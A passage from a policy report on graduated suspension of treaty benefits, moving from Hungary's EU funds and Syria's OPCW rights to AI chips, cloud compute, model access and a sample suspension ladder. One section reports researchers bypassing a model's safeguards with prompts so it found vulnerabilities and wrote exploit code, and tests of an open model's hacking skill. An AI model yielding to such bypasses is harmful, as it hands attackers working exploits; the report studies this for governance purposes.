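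The suspension had no end date, but under EU budget rules Hungary permanently lost each year's suspended commitments if the Council did not lift the measure within two years. A little over €1 billion expired at the end of 2024 and about as much a year later. The deadline put pressure on Hungary before each loss, but each loss reduced what it could still recover. By 2026 Hungary had lost a third of the original €6.3 billion. The reversible suspension had partly become a fine, which a new government had to bear for its predecessor's conduct.

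Viktor Orbán, prime minister since 2010, lost the election of April 2026 to Péter Magyar. Restoration then moved quickly:

- In late May, Magyar and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a deal covering €16.4 billion, pending legal reforms (Daniel Freund's *EU and Hungary Strike Agreement* (2026)). Hungary would also join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU, as The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* reports.
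- On 31 August, the deadline for the recovery fund, a Hungarian minister said the government had met every milestone and passed more than 100 pieces of legislation (Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026)).
- On 9 September, Hungary formally notified the Commission of its remedies for the Council's suspension, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026).
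- On 13 October, the Council ended the suspension and released €4.2 billion. Universities could rejoin the Erasmus+ exchange scheme and the Horizon Europe research programme in spring 2027, the government said (Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026)).
- On 20 November, the Commission cleared part of the recovery payment, as reported in Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

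### Did the milestones change Hungary?

Orbán's government made some reforms. It created an Integrity Authority to monitor EU spending, and in May 2023 parliament gave the judges' council more power over the courts. But although the conditions and the money on offer stayed the same for more than three years, the government left the central complaints about corruption unresolved, and most of the change came after voters replaced it.

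The suspension may have contributed to that result. Magyar campaigned on recovering the money and put the total at 13 percent of the Hungarian budget, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *After release of EU funds Magyar promises fight against corruption*. Hungarians had many other reasons to vote against a government in its sixteenth year, so nobody can say how many votes the frozen funds changed. The list of conditions was more clearly useful after the election, because the new government knew which laws it had to pass and could pass them within months.

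The claim that Hungary reformed only on paper fits the Orbán years fairly well. In December 2024 the government submitted a law on the public interest trusts, and the Commission found that it still left risks of conflicts of interest on their boards. A year later, Amnesty International Hungary judged that the government treated the conditions as a "ticking-the-box" exercise at best. It's too early to say the same of Magyar's government. Parliament has passed a hundred new laws, but whether they work can only be judged by investigations and cleaner contracts over several years.

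Hungary's vetoes probably also affected how much money was suspended. In December 2022 the Commission wanted to suspend 65 percent of the funding for the three programmes, or €7.5 billion. The member governments reduced this to 55 percent in the same few days that Hungary dropped its vetoes on €18 billion of aid to Ukraine and on a global minimum tax for companies. Their official reason was that Hungary had made some progress, but the Commission had taken that progress into account and kept its figure.

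A year later the Commission released the €10.2 billion (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023). The next day EU leaders met to decide on membership talks with Ukraine, and Orbán left the room so that the others could approve them. The European Parliament challenged the release in court. The evidence of a trade is weaker here, since Hungary had passed the law on the courts seven months earlier and the Commission had to rule on it at some point. Orbán also blocked a further €50 billion for Ukraine at the same summit, so if the Commission was trading the funds for his cooperation, it got only part of it.

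Even the suspicion that a recipient traded its veto for restored benefits weakens a suspension. In the formula above, u, the chance of restoration without compliance, is higher for a recipient that can make such a trade. If a treaty's members also need one another's votes elsewhere, the people who negotiate those votes should therefore have no role in certification.

### Syria's suspended rights

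In Syria's case the conditions were stricter, and the parties eventually restored the benefits without them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Syria joined in 2013. In April 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. That July the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to:

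- declare the facilities behind the chemical weapons used in those attacks;
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had;
- resolve every open question about its original declaration.

Syria took none of the three measures. On 21 April 2021 the Conference of the States Parties, in which all members sit, suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. According to OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the Conference would reinstate these rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three. Members approved the decision by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that many opponents objected that the organisation was becoming politicised.

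During the suspension, Syria still had to declare and destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. The suspension had little visible effect on Bashar al-Assad's government, which probably cared more about hiding its remaining weapons than about voting at the OPCW. When rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, 19 questions about Syria's declaration were still open, according to the Director-General's statement that month (OPCW (2024)).

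The new authorities let inspectors in and handed over documents, but they could not quickly meet conditions written for the old government because they had to find out what it had hidden. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), more than 100 locations may have been involved in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026 inspectors were still finding undeclared bombs and rockets, and the Syrian army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared. Syria had not completed any of the three measures.

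The parties instead changed the procedure in November 2025, when the Conference let the Executive Council decide on restoration "taking into account any progress made" and added that this set no precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). Syria amended its declaration in June 2026. On 9 July the Council restored all three rights by consensus, on a proposal with 67 sponsors, and approved plans for verifying and destroying some of the newly found material. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* points out that Syria had not fully met the original criterion and that its substantive obligations continued.

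The Council had a reasonable case for restoring Syria's vote. The Convention allows a suspension until the state "undertakes the necessary action" to conform, which is arguably a lower standard than completing that action. Refusing to restore the vote would also have punished people who were helping to uncover the weapons. Cooperation continued after Syria regained its vote. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

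The parties restored all the suspended benefits at once and had to work out the procedure as they went. A staged plan written in 2021 could have restored Syria's vote once it opened its sites and corrected its declaration, and its eligibility for the Council once it settled the remaining questions. The new government would then have known from its first day which benefits it could regain and how.

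### How restoration goes wrong

The three cases differ mainly in how hard the conditions were and who could decide that the recipient had met them.

| | Greece | Hungary | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit suspended | Trading emission rights | Cohesion funds, contracts with trusts | Voting and office-holding |
| Condition | A working system for estimating emissions | Anti-corruption measures | Full declaration of weapons and facilities |
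| Who certifies | Expert reviewers | The Commission | The Director-General |
| Who restores | The Enforcement Branch | The EU Council | The Conference, later the Executive Council |
| Length of suspension | 7 months | 3 years and 10 months | 5 years and 2 months |
| Condition met | Yes | Yes, according to the EU | No |

The conditions for restoring benefits can become stricter or looser during a suspension. The United States demanded more from Iraq in return for relief, which lowered r. The parties demanded less from Syria. They had a good reason, but another suspended state may now hope for the same treatment despite the statement about precedent. Treaties could let the certifying body accept an equivalent measure when the original has become impractical, and require a larger majority to add a condition than to remove one. They could also provide for provisional restoration after a change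 of government, with a fixed date for checking the new government's record.

Cosmetic compliance is most likely when a party can meet the conditions by producing documents. Kyoto's reviewers went to Greece and examined the system itself. When a reform takes time to show results, the provider can return most of the benefit when the law passes and the rest after the new body has operated for a year. Conditions that depend on results can be unfair, though, because even an honest prosecutor may not win a conviction within a year.

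Some measures stay in place after they no longer serve their purpose because governments fear losing credibility if they soften them, as happened with Zimbabwe. The Kyoto rule, which requires whoever wants to continue a measure to justify it, would help in such cases if someone other than the provider wrote the report. It wouldn't help with a recipient like Assad's Syria, where any honest report would have shown that the breach was continuing.

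A recipient may comply just long enough to recover its benefits, or a new coup may undo its return to compliance, as in Fiji. A treaty can discourage this by returning a repeat offender directly to its previous level of suspension. Because a larger cut also harms a compliant state more after a false alarm, this rule should apply only to the same kind of violation and expire after a few years of good conduct.

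## Which AI benefits can be withdrawn in part

The EU could release most of Hungary's suspended money because it had never paid the money out. A provider keeps that kind of control over only some AI benefits. It can reopen an account on its own servers within hours, but it cannot control a chip already in the recipient's data centre. Before drafters choose the size of a cut or the order of the steps, they need to know which benefits a provider can reduce by a set amount and later return.

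| Benefit | What the provider can meter | Speed of a cut | Speed of restoration | Who controls it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip deliveries | Number, total processing power, chip generation | Next shipment, with an effect that builds over months | Months, if the supplier has stock | Chipmakers and exporting governments | Every chip already delivered |
| Installed chips | Nothing, unless the chips need a licence | When a licence expires | Days, with a new licence | The recipient | The chips |
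| Rented cloud compute | Chip-hours, chip type, cluster size | Hours | Hours, if the capacity is still free | The cloud company and its government | Data and models it has copied out |
| Remote access to models | Requests, model version, user group, type of task | Hours | About a day | The developer and its government | Past answers and anything built from them |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | No cut is possible | Not needed | The recipient | The model, permanently |
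| Updates and technical help | Versions, staff hours | At once | Days to weeks | The developer or chipmaker | The current version and any skills learned |

Installed chips and downloaded weights are stocks that the recipient already holds, while the other four benefits are flows that the provider must keep supplying. A provider can usually cut only the flows, and how much this hurts the recipient depends on the size of its stock.

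### New chips compared with rented compute

Suppose a state owns 100,000 AI chips and expects 20,000 more each year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the state owns about half a percent of the total. If the provider halts all deliveries, the state's existing chips continue to work, but it loses about 1,667 new chips a month, or 1.7 percent of its stock.

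A second state rents 100,000 chips from foreign cloud companies. If the companies cut its access by 25 percent, it loses the use of 25,000 chips the same day.

| Time since the cut | Chips withheld by halting deliveries | Shortfall against the expected stock | Chips withheld by the rental cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,667 | 1.6% | 25,000 |
| 6 months | 10,000 | 9.1% | 25,000 |
| 12 months | 20,000 | 16.7% | 25,000 |
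| 20 months | 33,333 | 25.0% | 25,000 |

The delivery halt takes 15 months to withhold as many chips as the rental cut, and 20 months to leave the first state with a quarter fewer chips than it expected to have. In the first month, the rental cut removes 30 times as much computing time as the delivery halt, and the total computing time lost becomes equal only after two and a half years.

The example assumes that all chips are equally powerful and never wear out. If each new chip does twice the work of an old one, the halt withholds 3.3 percent of the state's capacity a month. If a tenth of the old chips also fail or are retired each year, the stock shrinks by about 833 a month. These changes make the halt more effective, but it still works slowly. It might influence a government that is planning its next data centre, but it would do little about a forbidden training run that ends in six weeks.

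Restoring deliveries is also slow. If a provider halts deliveries for a year and then resumes its usual 1,667 chips a month, the state remains permanently 20,000 chips behind. To make up the loss, the provider must also ship the backlog, but it may have sold those chips to someone else by then. A treaty could require it to hold them in reserve, perhaps renting them out in the meantime, although they would still be a year older on delivery.

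A supplier can also reduce a benefit by lowering the quality of what it supplies. In early December 2026 the United States Congress was close to adding three chip-export bills to its annual defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. One would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The US government still allowed sales of the previous generation case by case. These export controls are not part of a treaty, but a graduated suspension could also withhold the newest generation first.

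### Country caps: the diffusion rule of 2025

The most detailed plan for rationing chips by country was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes its three tiers: eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under an arms embargo could get almost nothing, and everyone else faced a cap. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

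The caps were quotas of "total processing performance", according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). This unit adds up the speed of the chips, so a country could not get round its quota by ordering fewer but faster ones. A ladder could lower such a quota step by step, but this would only reduce the flow of new chips. If the yearly allowance of the state in the example fell from 20,000 chips to 15,000, it would receive about 417 fewer chips a month, or 0.4 percent of its stock.

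A country's tier also depended little on its conduct. Middle-tier countries had broken no agreement, and some were American allies that strongly criticised the rule. States evidently regard a low cap as a penalty even when nobody has accused them of anything. A treaty could avoid this by using one formula to set the caps of all compliant members and lowering a cap only after a finding of non-compliance.

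Caps work only if chips stay where the supplier sent them. In 2025 the American congressman Bill Foster, a former chip designer, told Reuters that there were credible reports of large-scale smuggling. He later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, for example by having the chips signal their location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster as saying that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could do it.

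### Rented compute

Cloud companies already have most of what they need to cut access in part. They record chip-hours and chip types to bill customers, and they suspend accounts for many reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware, and lists both billing records and access control among those governments could use now.

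The provider can choose what to reduce. If it cuts all chip-hours by 25 percent, the recipient's government decides who gets less, as with any cut in quantity. If it instead limits how many connected chips one customer may use at once, it blocks large training runs without affecting smaller users. This limit is closer to the concern of most AI agreements, though it becomes less effective as developers learn to train across scattered sites. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) this way, over ordinary internet connections.

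A suspension does not have to destroy work in progress. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a recipient that loses access to its chips in the middle of a run can continue later from the last copy. The treaty should state whether the recipient may download that copy. Allowing the download would let it finish the run on another company's machines, but under a ban, an honest laboratory could lose months of work because of a false alarm. Keeping the copy in storage until the dispute ends would preserve the work and prevent the recipient from finishing the run elsewhere.

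The provider loses most of its advantage if the rented machines are on the recipient's territory, where the government could seize them. Even if they are elsewhere, a customer can open an account with another company, or split its work among several so that none of them sees the total. Ansari considers it simple to check customers' identities at one company but difficult to do so across many. A treaty that cuts rented compute therefore needs cloud companies to share at least their customers' names and chip-hours.

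### Chips that need a renewable licence

If installed chips needed regular permission to keep working, their use would become an ongoing benefit that could be withdrawn. Researchers call this arrangement an operating licence, or offline licensing. Before running, the chip checks a digitally signed file. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the file could specify the chip, an expiry date and a fixed amount of computation or running time. The chip would not need an internet connection, since someone could bring the file on a physical drive. The authority that signs the files can withdraw permission by not signing the next one.

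This allows two kinds of partial cut. For 100,000 chips, the authority could renew only 75,000 licences, leaving the recipient with fewer chips at full speed, or it could renew all of them with three-quarters of the usual computation, which would slow every chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes softening the effect with a carve-out inside the chip that always permits a basic set of safe uses. In another design Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence keeps running at 1 percent of its normal speed.

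Shorter licences make a cut take effect faster. If licences last a year and expire evenly across it, refusing all renewals stops about 8,333 chips a month, five times the effect of halting deliveries. With 30-day licences, all the chips stop within a month. But short licences are more dangerous for a compliant state, because a lost drive or a cyberattack on the licensing office could shut down computers in the state's hospitals. A grace period in which chips run at reduced speed would give the office time to fix the problem.

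On-chip metering, hardware-enforced licences and hardware off-switches were not ready in 2026. Ansari classes them as still needing research and development, meaning that they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature. Some components already exist. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can check that its firmware is genuine and report its condition to an outside computer. Firmware updates might also add licences to current chips, but the owner would have to install them.

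Treaty proposals already call for controls that engineers are still developing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four include kill switches and three include licences in firmware. One of those three, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to pause large training runs worldwide. It acknowledges that not all mechanisms requiring new hardware are ready to use.

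Older chips would remain outside the scheme for years. Even if every new chip in the earlier example had a licence from tomorrow, it would take five years of deliveries before half of the state's chips had one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting older AI chips on an international register so that nobody could gather them in secret.

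There are also two serious objections to the idea itself. One is that the recipient holds the chip and can pay experts to open it, whereas the H100's security protections were meant for companies sharing a cloud, where the customer never touches the hardware. Ansari answers that even a powerful state could not economically alter thousands of chips one at a time, and that the chips only need to show evidence of tampering when inspectors look. This is fairly convincing for attacks on single chips, but it does not address a flaw in the shared design, which would affect all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that fixing such a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

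The other objection is that licensed chips weaken sovereignty, because a government that accepts them lets foreigners switch off chips used by its researchers, its companies and perhaps its army. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the licence mechanism, it might hide flaws that let it restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. Ansari expects many states to find a remote off-switch unacceptable however well it is engineered.

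Sharing control over a licence among several governments helps less than it seems to. If all of them must sign, any one can shut the recipient down, but if one signature is enough, any government friendly to the recipient can keep it running and a suspension has no effect. A majority vote avoids both problems, but Ansari found no detailed design for one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more modest option that would let other parties observe the licensing without being able to refuse it. This would help inspectors but would not withdraw any benefit from the recipient.

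American lawmakers have been cautious as well. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster planned to have regulators stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The draft Chip Security Act instead prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. On slowing chips, it called only for a feasibility study.

### Remote access and the withdrawal of June 2026

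A developer that runs a model on its own machines has the finest control over access. It can limit the number of requests, offer an older version, exclude a user group or refuse a kind of task. In June 2026 the United States government showed how quickly such access can end, and how badly a partial cut can go when nobody has prepared for it. This was a unilateral export control, with no treaty involved, and the government had not accused any state of breaking a promise.

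On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

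The US Commerce Department responded on 12 June by requiring a licence before any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. The directive reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

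On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted, Fortune (2026) reported. The exemption restored access for about 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

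The government wanted a partial cut that treated Americans and foreigners differently, but Anthropic could not tell them apart, so the cut was total. The exemption of 26 June was easier to carry out because Mythos 5 had only ever gone to selected partners, and Anthropic presumably knew who they were. It had no such list for the public users of Fable 5.

A provider that wants to suspend one recipient therefore has to separate users before any dispute begins. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A treaty would probably sort users instead by the state they work for or live in and by whether they belong to an exempt group. For each large customer, the developer would need a verified identity, a label for the state, another for any exemption,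 and a switch that suspends access based only on those labels. It should also test the switch, for example by suspending a few volunteer accounts for an hour.

Separation requires users to give up some privacy, and resellers or false addresses will still let some people through. The developer could limit the burden by verifying only organisations and heavy users, because a state whose ministries and laboratories lose their accounts has lost most of the benefit, even if some citizens keep theirs.

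Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 was more selective. The company trained an additional classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks more than 99 percent of such attempts and that the requests go to an older, weaker model instead. A provider could likewise send a suspended recipient's requests on cybersecurity or chip design to a weaker model and answer its medical requests as before. The drawback is false positives, since the new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

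The order may have been close to a false alarm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, though the company had an obvious interest in that result. But Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so officials had some reason to act before they were sure. They lacked a smaller first measure, such as blocking the disputed kind of request while both sides studied the evidence.

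The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American officials had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to regulate such access. Mayer Brown calls the government's new reading unprecedented, and a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order. If a treaty relies on companies to carry out a suspension, the domestic law governing each provider needs to authorise it clearly, or a court may block it halfway through.

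According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The case probably made potential recipients more interested in written triggers, notice and exemptions. It doesn't show whether a cut changes a state's conduct, because the order set no conditions for any state to meet.

### Weights, updates and technical help

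Downloaded weights are the benefit least suited to graduated suspension, because the provider cannot recall them. Nor can it repair them, as Ansari notes of openly released models. Suspending this benefit would therefore do no harm after a false alarm, but it would also have no effect on a real violator. Providers that want to keep some influence should offer remote access instead, at least for their strongest models.

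The provider can still withhold later versions. The loss depends on how fast AI is progressing. If a year-old model does half the useful work of a new one, a state that goes a year without updates loses half the benefit, though it loses almost nothing in the first month. The provider can restore the full benefit at once by sending the latest version.

Technical help is similar. A chipmaker or developer can recall its engineers and cancel training places within days, but the recipient's staff remember what they have learned, so the recipient feels the loss only later, when equipment breaks or it wants to expand. Replacing a dispersed team may take weeks, so a provider might move its staff to other work nearby instead of dismissing them.

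Fixes for security flaws should be exempt from suspension. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI systems may be finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations can close them. Criminals could more easily break into a data centre that lacked these fixes, then steal models or use its chips. Withholding fixes to put pressure on one government would therefore make everyone less safe. A similar argument applies to defensive cybersecurity tools for hospitals and power companies, provided the developer can confirm who is using them.

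### Open models and rival suppliers

The deterrence model was based on the assumption that a recipient could not replace what it lost. By 2026, this assumption was weak for AI models. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download. In the June case, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples.

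Its successor, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of the leading closed models, which developers offer only by remote access. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code of the attacker's choice, out of 41 recent browser-engine flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
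| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on the first benchmark, the highest of any open model, against 24 percent for the previous leader. The closed models still did much better, and on the most difficult task the gap was total. But the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

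On the network attack, Kimi K3 got about 60 percent as far as the closed models. If it could replace 60 percent of the value of remote access in general, a recipient that lost all access would lose only 40 of every 100 units of benefit, and the largest gain that a total cut could deter would fall from the 170 calculated earlier to about 68. The share it could replace will vary with the use. A ministry that wants summaries of documents might lose little, while a laboratory working on the most difficult problems might lose nearly all the benefit of access.

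Running an open model still takes chips, but only a small share of a large national stock. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill the memory of 35 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. Serving millions of users would take far more chips, but the state with 100,000 chips could clearly do it during a halt in deliveries. A state that rents all its compute is in a weaker position, because its provider can cut off access to the model and the machines at the same time.

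Chips are harder to replace than models. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Assessments differ on how far behind China is. Ansari cites one in which China's manufacturing is generations behind in key areas and another in which its recent chips are approaching parity with Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic study in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation.

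Rival suppliers also have their own interests. China could restrict its companies' future models, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, so a state that switches to Chinese weights has no guarantee of getting later versions. A treaty can reduce this kind of switching by including the main suppliers and obliging them not to fill the gap when one of them suspends a recipient. These commitments would not affect models that developers have already published.

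Over time, fear of a cut can alone lead states to build a rival service. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or revived their own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, even though many European governments were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski think the same could happen with AI, where assurances are even less credible because private companies own the models. A treaty right to continued access, with published grounds for suspension, would give states less reason to pay for duplicates, but the most cautious will probably build some anyway.

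## Designing a suspension ladder for an AI agreement

Researchers have written far more about detecting violations of an AI agreement than about how a violator would lose benefits in stages and get them back. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, distinguish between an agreement's rules, the institution that penalises violations and the technical means of enforcement, but analyse only the technical means. A few proposals contain parts of a suspension ladder.

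### What the proposals contain

The most detailed response clauses are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor every sizeable cluster of AI chips. A dispute would go through these steps:

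1. A member tells another member, the director-general and the Executive Council about its concern.
2. The other member acknowledges this within 36 hours and gives a clarification within five days.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Council can collect evidence or call an inspection, and the host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring or new limits on AI activities, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions".

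The five-day deadline is half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and MIRI's commentary says even five days may be too long.

The first three steps come in order, but the fourth is an unranked list of options, so the Council could respond to the same violation by asking for extra cameras or for the surrender of a data centre. The draft does rank its coercive measures elsewhere. Except in an emergency, a state must try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before it takes protective actions, which include sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes.

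The draft also offers a benefit to members, who may buy and run AI chips under supervision while non-members may not. But this benefit depends on membership, and no clause lets the Council withhold, say, a quarter of a member's new chips over a missed declaration. The closest provision requires a state to power off its chips if inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing.

Restoration criteria exist only for the use of force. A state that sabotages a foreign data centre must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. A state that gave up its chips would have no similar assurance that they would be returned.

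Voting rules can also block a suspension ladder. MIRI's draft requires consensus on the Executive Council for an inspection, and the Council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets a majority of a 15-member council decide. The two powers would probably be more willing to accept the later rule, but a ladder that needs their consensus at the inspection stage won't be applied to either of them.

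*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six layers of verification, gives more help with evidence that is suspicious but inconclusive. It lists five responses, each more drastic than the last:

- ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts;
- concentrate inspections on the doubtful site or organisation;
- use more intrusive methods, such as letting inspectors read the developer's code;
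- demand that the state turn off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation;
- impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

Partial penalties are meant for a state that splits one serious violation into several ambiguous ones. Suppose a council receives five findings about the same state, each with a 40 percent chance of reflecting a real violation. If the council judges each finding separately and acts only when a violation is more likely than not, it will dismiss all five. But if the findings are independent, the chance that the state is innocent every time is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The council should therefore keep a running count of ambiguous findings. It also has to check that they are independent, because five alarms from the same faulty sensor provide no more evidence than one.

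A state loses the same amount on average whether it is certain to lose half its benefits or has a 50% chance of losing all of them. The certain cut is the better design because otherwise a compliant state could lose everything on evidence that everyone admits is weak.

Among newer proposals, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closest to a ladder. Its responses escalate from suspending a certification to referral, and then to export controls and loss of access to governed pools of compute.

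### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is the author's illustration, and its numbers are only starting points. It is for a hypothetical state that owns 20,000 AI chips, rents another 20,000 from foreign cloud companies, expects 1,000 new chips a month and uses frontier models remotely. The treaty bans training runs above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Its benefits are worth 100 a year to the state. Rented compute accounts for 50, access to models for 30, and new chips and technical help for 20.

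| Rung | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Deadline | Cut | Carve-outs | Restoration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Late or incomplete declaration | Filing record | Acknowledge in 36 hours, correct in 14 days | None | None needed | Complete declaration |
| 2. Hold | Declaration still missing after 14 days, or an ambiguous finding that five days of talks leave open | Filing record, or reasonable suspicion | 30 days, then rung 3 if the state withholds information | New chips go into reserve, technical help stops | Security fixes, spare parts for registered critical users | Declaration passes a spot check, or inspectors settle the doubt; backlog ships in 30 days |
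| 3. Partial cut | State blocks an inspection for over 24 hours | Inspectors' signed report | Five days of talks, then the cut; rung 4 after 30 days | Rung 2, a quarter of rented chips (largest clusters first) and the newest models | Registered hospitals, emergency services, utilities and cyber defenders | Inspectors complete the visit; access returns in 48 hours |
| 4. Full cut | Forbidden training run, or 30 days of blocked inspection | Clear evidence from two independent sources, or the inspection record | Ten-day hearing | All deliveries, rented compute and model access | Same as rung 3 | Run over, weights sealed, hidden chips under monitoring; half returns then, half after six clean months |
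| Emergency | Forbidden run that may finish before talks do | More likely than not, according to two technical reviewers | Cut at once, hearing in 72 hours, lapse after 14 days unless the council confirms | Suspect accounts and all large clusters of rented chips | All other uses | Inspectors clear the suspicion, or the cut lapses; the provider makes up lost chip-hours |

Technical staff make the findings. Rungs 2 and 3 take effect unless two-thirds of the council, excluding the recipient, votes to stop them. Rung 4 needs a majority in favour, because a full cut does the most damage if the finding is wrong. The director-general, acting alone, can order the emergency cut. Under the earlier MIRI text, the director-general can similarly tighten the training limits at once if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

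None of the rungs slows the 20,000 chips that the state already owns. Chips that need a renewable licence would make it possible to slow them, but engineers haven't finished developing such chips. For now, the state's chips stay under monitoring, and the rungs reduce only what the provider still supplies.

As under the IAEA's rules, a blocked inspection counts as a breach in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests the other parties could also presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide. The ladder does not apply that presumption during the first 30 days.

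### Three cases

The first case is a late declaration. The earlier MIRI text requires each state to update its register of chip clusters every 90 days. The state in the example misses a deadline because two of its data-centre companies have merged and their inventories don't match. It acknowledges the notice the next day and files on day 12, so it loses nothing. If it had filed on day 35, the provider would have held back about 700 chips for three weeks and then shipped them.

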